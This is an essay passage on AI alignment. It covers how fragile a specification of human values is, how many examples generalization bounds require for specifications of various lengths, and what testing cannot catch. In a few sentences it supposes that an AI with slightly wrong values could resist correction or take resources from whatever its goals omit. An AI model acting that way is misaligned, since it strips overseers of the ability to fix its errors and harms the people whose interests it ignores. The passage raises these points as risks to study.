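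Whether an error matters depends partly on how the description is arranged. Changing one bit of an uncompressed recording might add a faint click, but changing one bit of the 20-bit number that identifies a song in a library selects a different song, perhaps in a different style. If the library puts similar songs next to each other, an error in the last bit does little harm, but an error in the first bit still selects a song half a library away. Compression removes the repetition that would have revealed or limited a mistake, so the shortest specification may also be the most vulnerable to errors.

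Repeating a specification takes little space, since even three copies of Anthropic's constitution would take up only 360 kilobytes. The copies would protect against accidental errors in storage or transmission, but not against the more worrying mistakes, those made by the people who wrote the text or the system that interpreted it.

The effect of a mistake also depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose ten things matter to people, and a system has 100 units of effort to divide among them. The specification leaves out freedom, so the system puts no effort into it and 11.1 units into each of the other nine. If the value of each thing is the square root of the effort it receives, and the ten values are added, the total is 30, about 5% less than the 31.6 from dividing the effort equally among all ten. If the values are multiplied instead, the total is zero because the value of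 freedom is zero.

People who worry about fragility have something closer to the second case in mind. They also point out that a powerful system's mistakes wouldn't be random. If its goals leave out something people care about, the system has a reason to take resources away from that thing whenever those resources would be useful elsewhere.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives reasons to doubt that values are so fragile that every error would be fatal. Either every part would have to be about equally vital, which would be a huge coincidence, or all the parts would have to interact strongly with each other. Evolved systems tend not to have that sort of dependence, because it makes them easy to break. In fields such as medicine and parenting, a few mistakes are quickly fatal, but many more are just harmful or annoying. Even on a plane, most parts of the seats, kitchens and lights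 can fail without causing a crash.

The post illustrates this with a thought experiment. Humans discover a planet whose intelligent inhabitants have wiped themselves out, and decide to bring the species back. They grow a first generation in artificial wombs and raise the children with robot puppets that look like adults. Human instincts about alien children would often be wrong, but the humans would have the aliens' books and videos, and a language model trained on the aliens' writing. The children could also complain. The post's guess is that the chance of accidentally killing the whole first generation is below 10%, and the chance of soon doing better than abusive alien parents would have done is above 50%.

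This is a reasonable argument against the claim that 99.9% can never be enough. But a 10% risk that seems acceptable for a small, replaceable test group would be appalling for humanity. The humans in charge of the project also already want the children to flourish and will listen when they complain, an advantage that an AI developer might not have. An AI system with slightly wrong values might resist correction, so an error that people could otherwise have fixed easily might become permanent.

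The post makes exceptions for systems operating close to an engineering limit and for contests with an intelligent opponent, where small errors can be fatal. It argues that people should never enter such a contest with a system smarter than they are. Much of the disagreement about the last bits is therefore about whether a few important parts, such as a willingness to accept correction, will be right from the start.

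How often the system acts matters too. A system that makes a million decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong would make 1,000 mistakes a day. If one in 1,000 of those mistakes does permanent damage, that would happen once a day on average. A longer specification might prevent many of these mistakes, but someone would need evidence that the extra bits were right.

### What length costs in evidence

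A specification chosen from many candidates may match people's verdicts on a set of examples by luck, and then do worse on new ones. Similarly, if 1,024 people each toss a coin ten times, on average one of them will get ten heads without any special skill. There are more possible long specifications than short ones, so it takes more examples to rule out luck when choosing a long one.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a limit on how large this effect can be for a model that has had further training. Suppose each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and researchers sample many answers to each question, so that chance variation in the model's output hardly matters. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average score on new questions will be lower than its average on the training questions by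 no more than:

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

C is the length in bits of the change to the model, and m is the number of training questions. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The 26-byte adapter takes up 208 bits, so the sum inside the brackets is 144.2 + 10.7 + 3.7, or about 158.5. To keep the possible drop to 10 percentage points, or 0.1, m has to be at least

158.5 / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 7,900 questions

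The same calculation gives the number of examples for other lengths:

| Description | Length in bits | Examples for a 10-point guarantee | Examples for a 1-point guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 26-byte adapter | 208 | about 8,000 | about 800,000 |
| A short program for school maths | 4,358 | about 150,000 | about 15 million |
| Anthropic's constitution, at 1 bit per letter | 120,000 | about 4.2 million | about 420 million |
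| What an adult has learned of their native language | 12.5 million | about 430 million | about 43 billion |

At a precision of 10 points, each extra bit adds about 35 examples. If a person took 30 seconds to judge each example, 8,000 examples would take less than two weeks of full-time work, and 430 million would take about 1,800 years. This kind of guarantee would therefore take a great deal of work for a specification of a few megabytes, even though storing one is trivial.

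The bound is sufficient but not necessary, since a learner with a suitable prior could do well with far fewer examples, even though the formula couldn't prove it in advance. The formula can be useful in practice when descriptions are short. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with a large adapter, then transferred what it had learned to a much smaller adapter and rounded off its numbers. The small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the performance. In four areas, including mathematics and programming, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the models' actual accuracy.

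A developer can also check a long specification with far fewer examples by fixing it first and then collecting new examples to test it. The penalty for length applies when the same examples help to choose the specification and to test it. With new examples the penalty disappears, because only one candidate could fit them by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 150 examples are then enough to be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than 10 percentage points above the measured one, whether the specification is 208 bits long or 12.5 million. If the system makes no mistakes in 3,000 new cases, its error rate is very probably below one in 1,000.

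Both kinds of guarantee hold only for cases like those in the sample, and only for the score the researchers chose. If the people who give the verdicts share a blind spot, a system can agree with them perfectly and have it too. An average score also treats all mistakes alike unless it weights the worst ones more heavily. A system that was wrong in one case in 1,000 would pass many tests, even if that was the only case in which it could do irreversible harm.

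Zhu and colleagues leave out environments that change between training and use. They allow for tests on a different kind of case, but somebody first has to collect such cases and label them correctly. A developer can collect thousands of verdicts on household chores or medical advice, but it would be much harder to collect a fair sample of the situations that an AI system more capable than any human might face or create.
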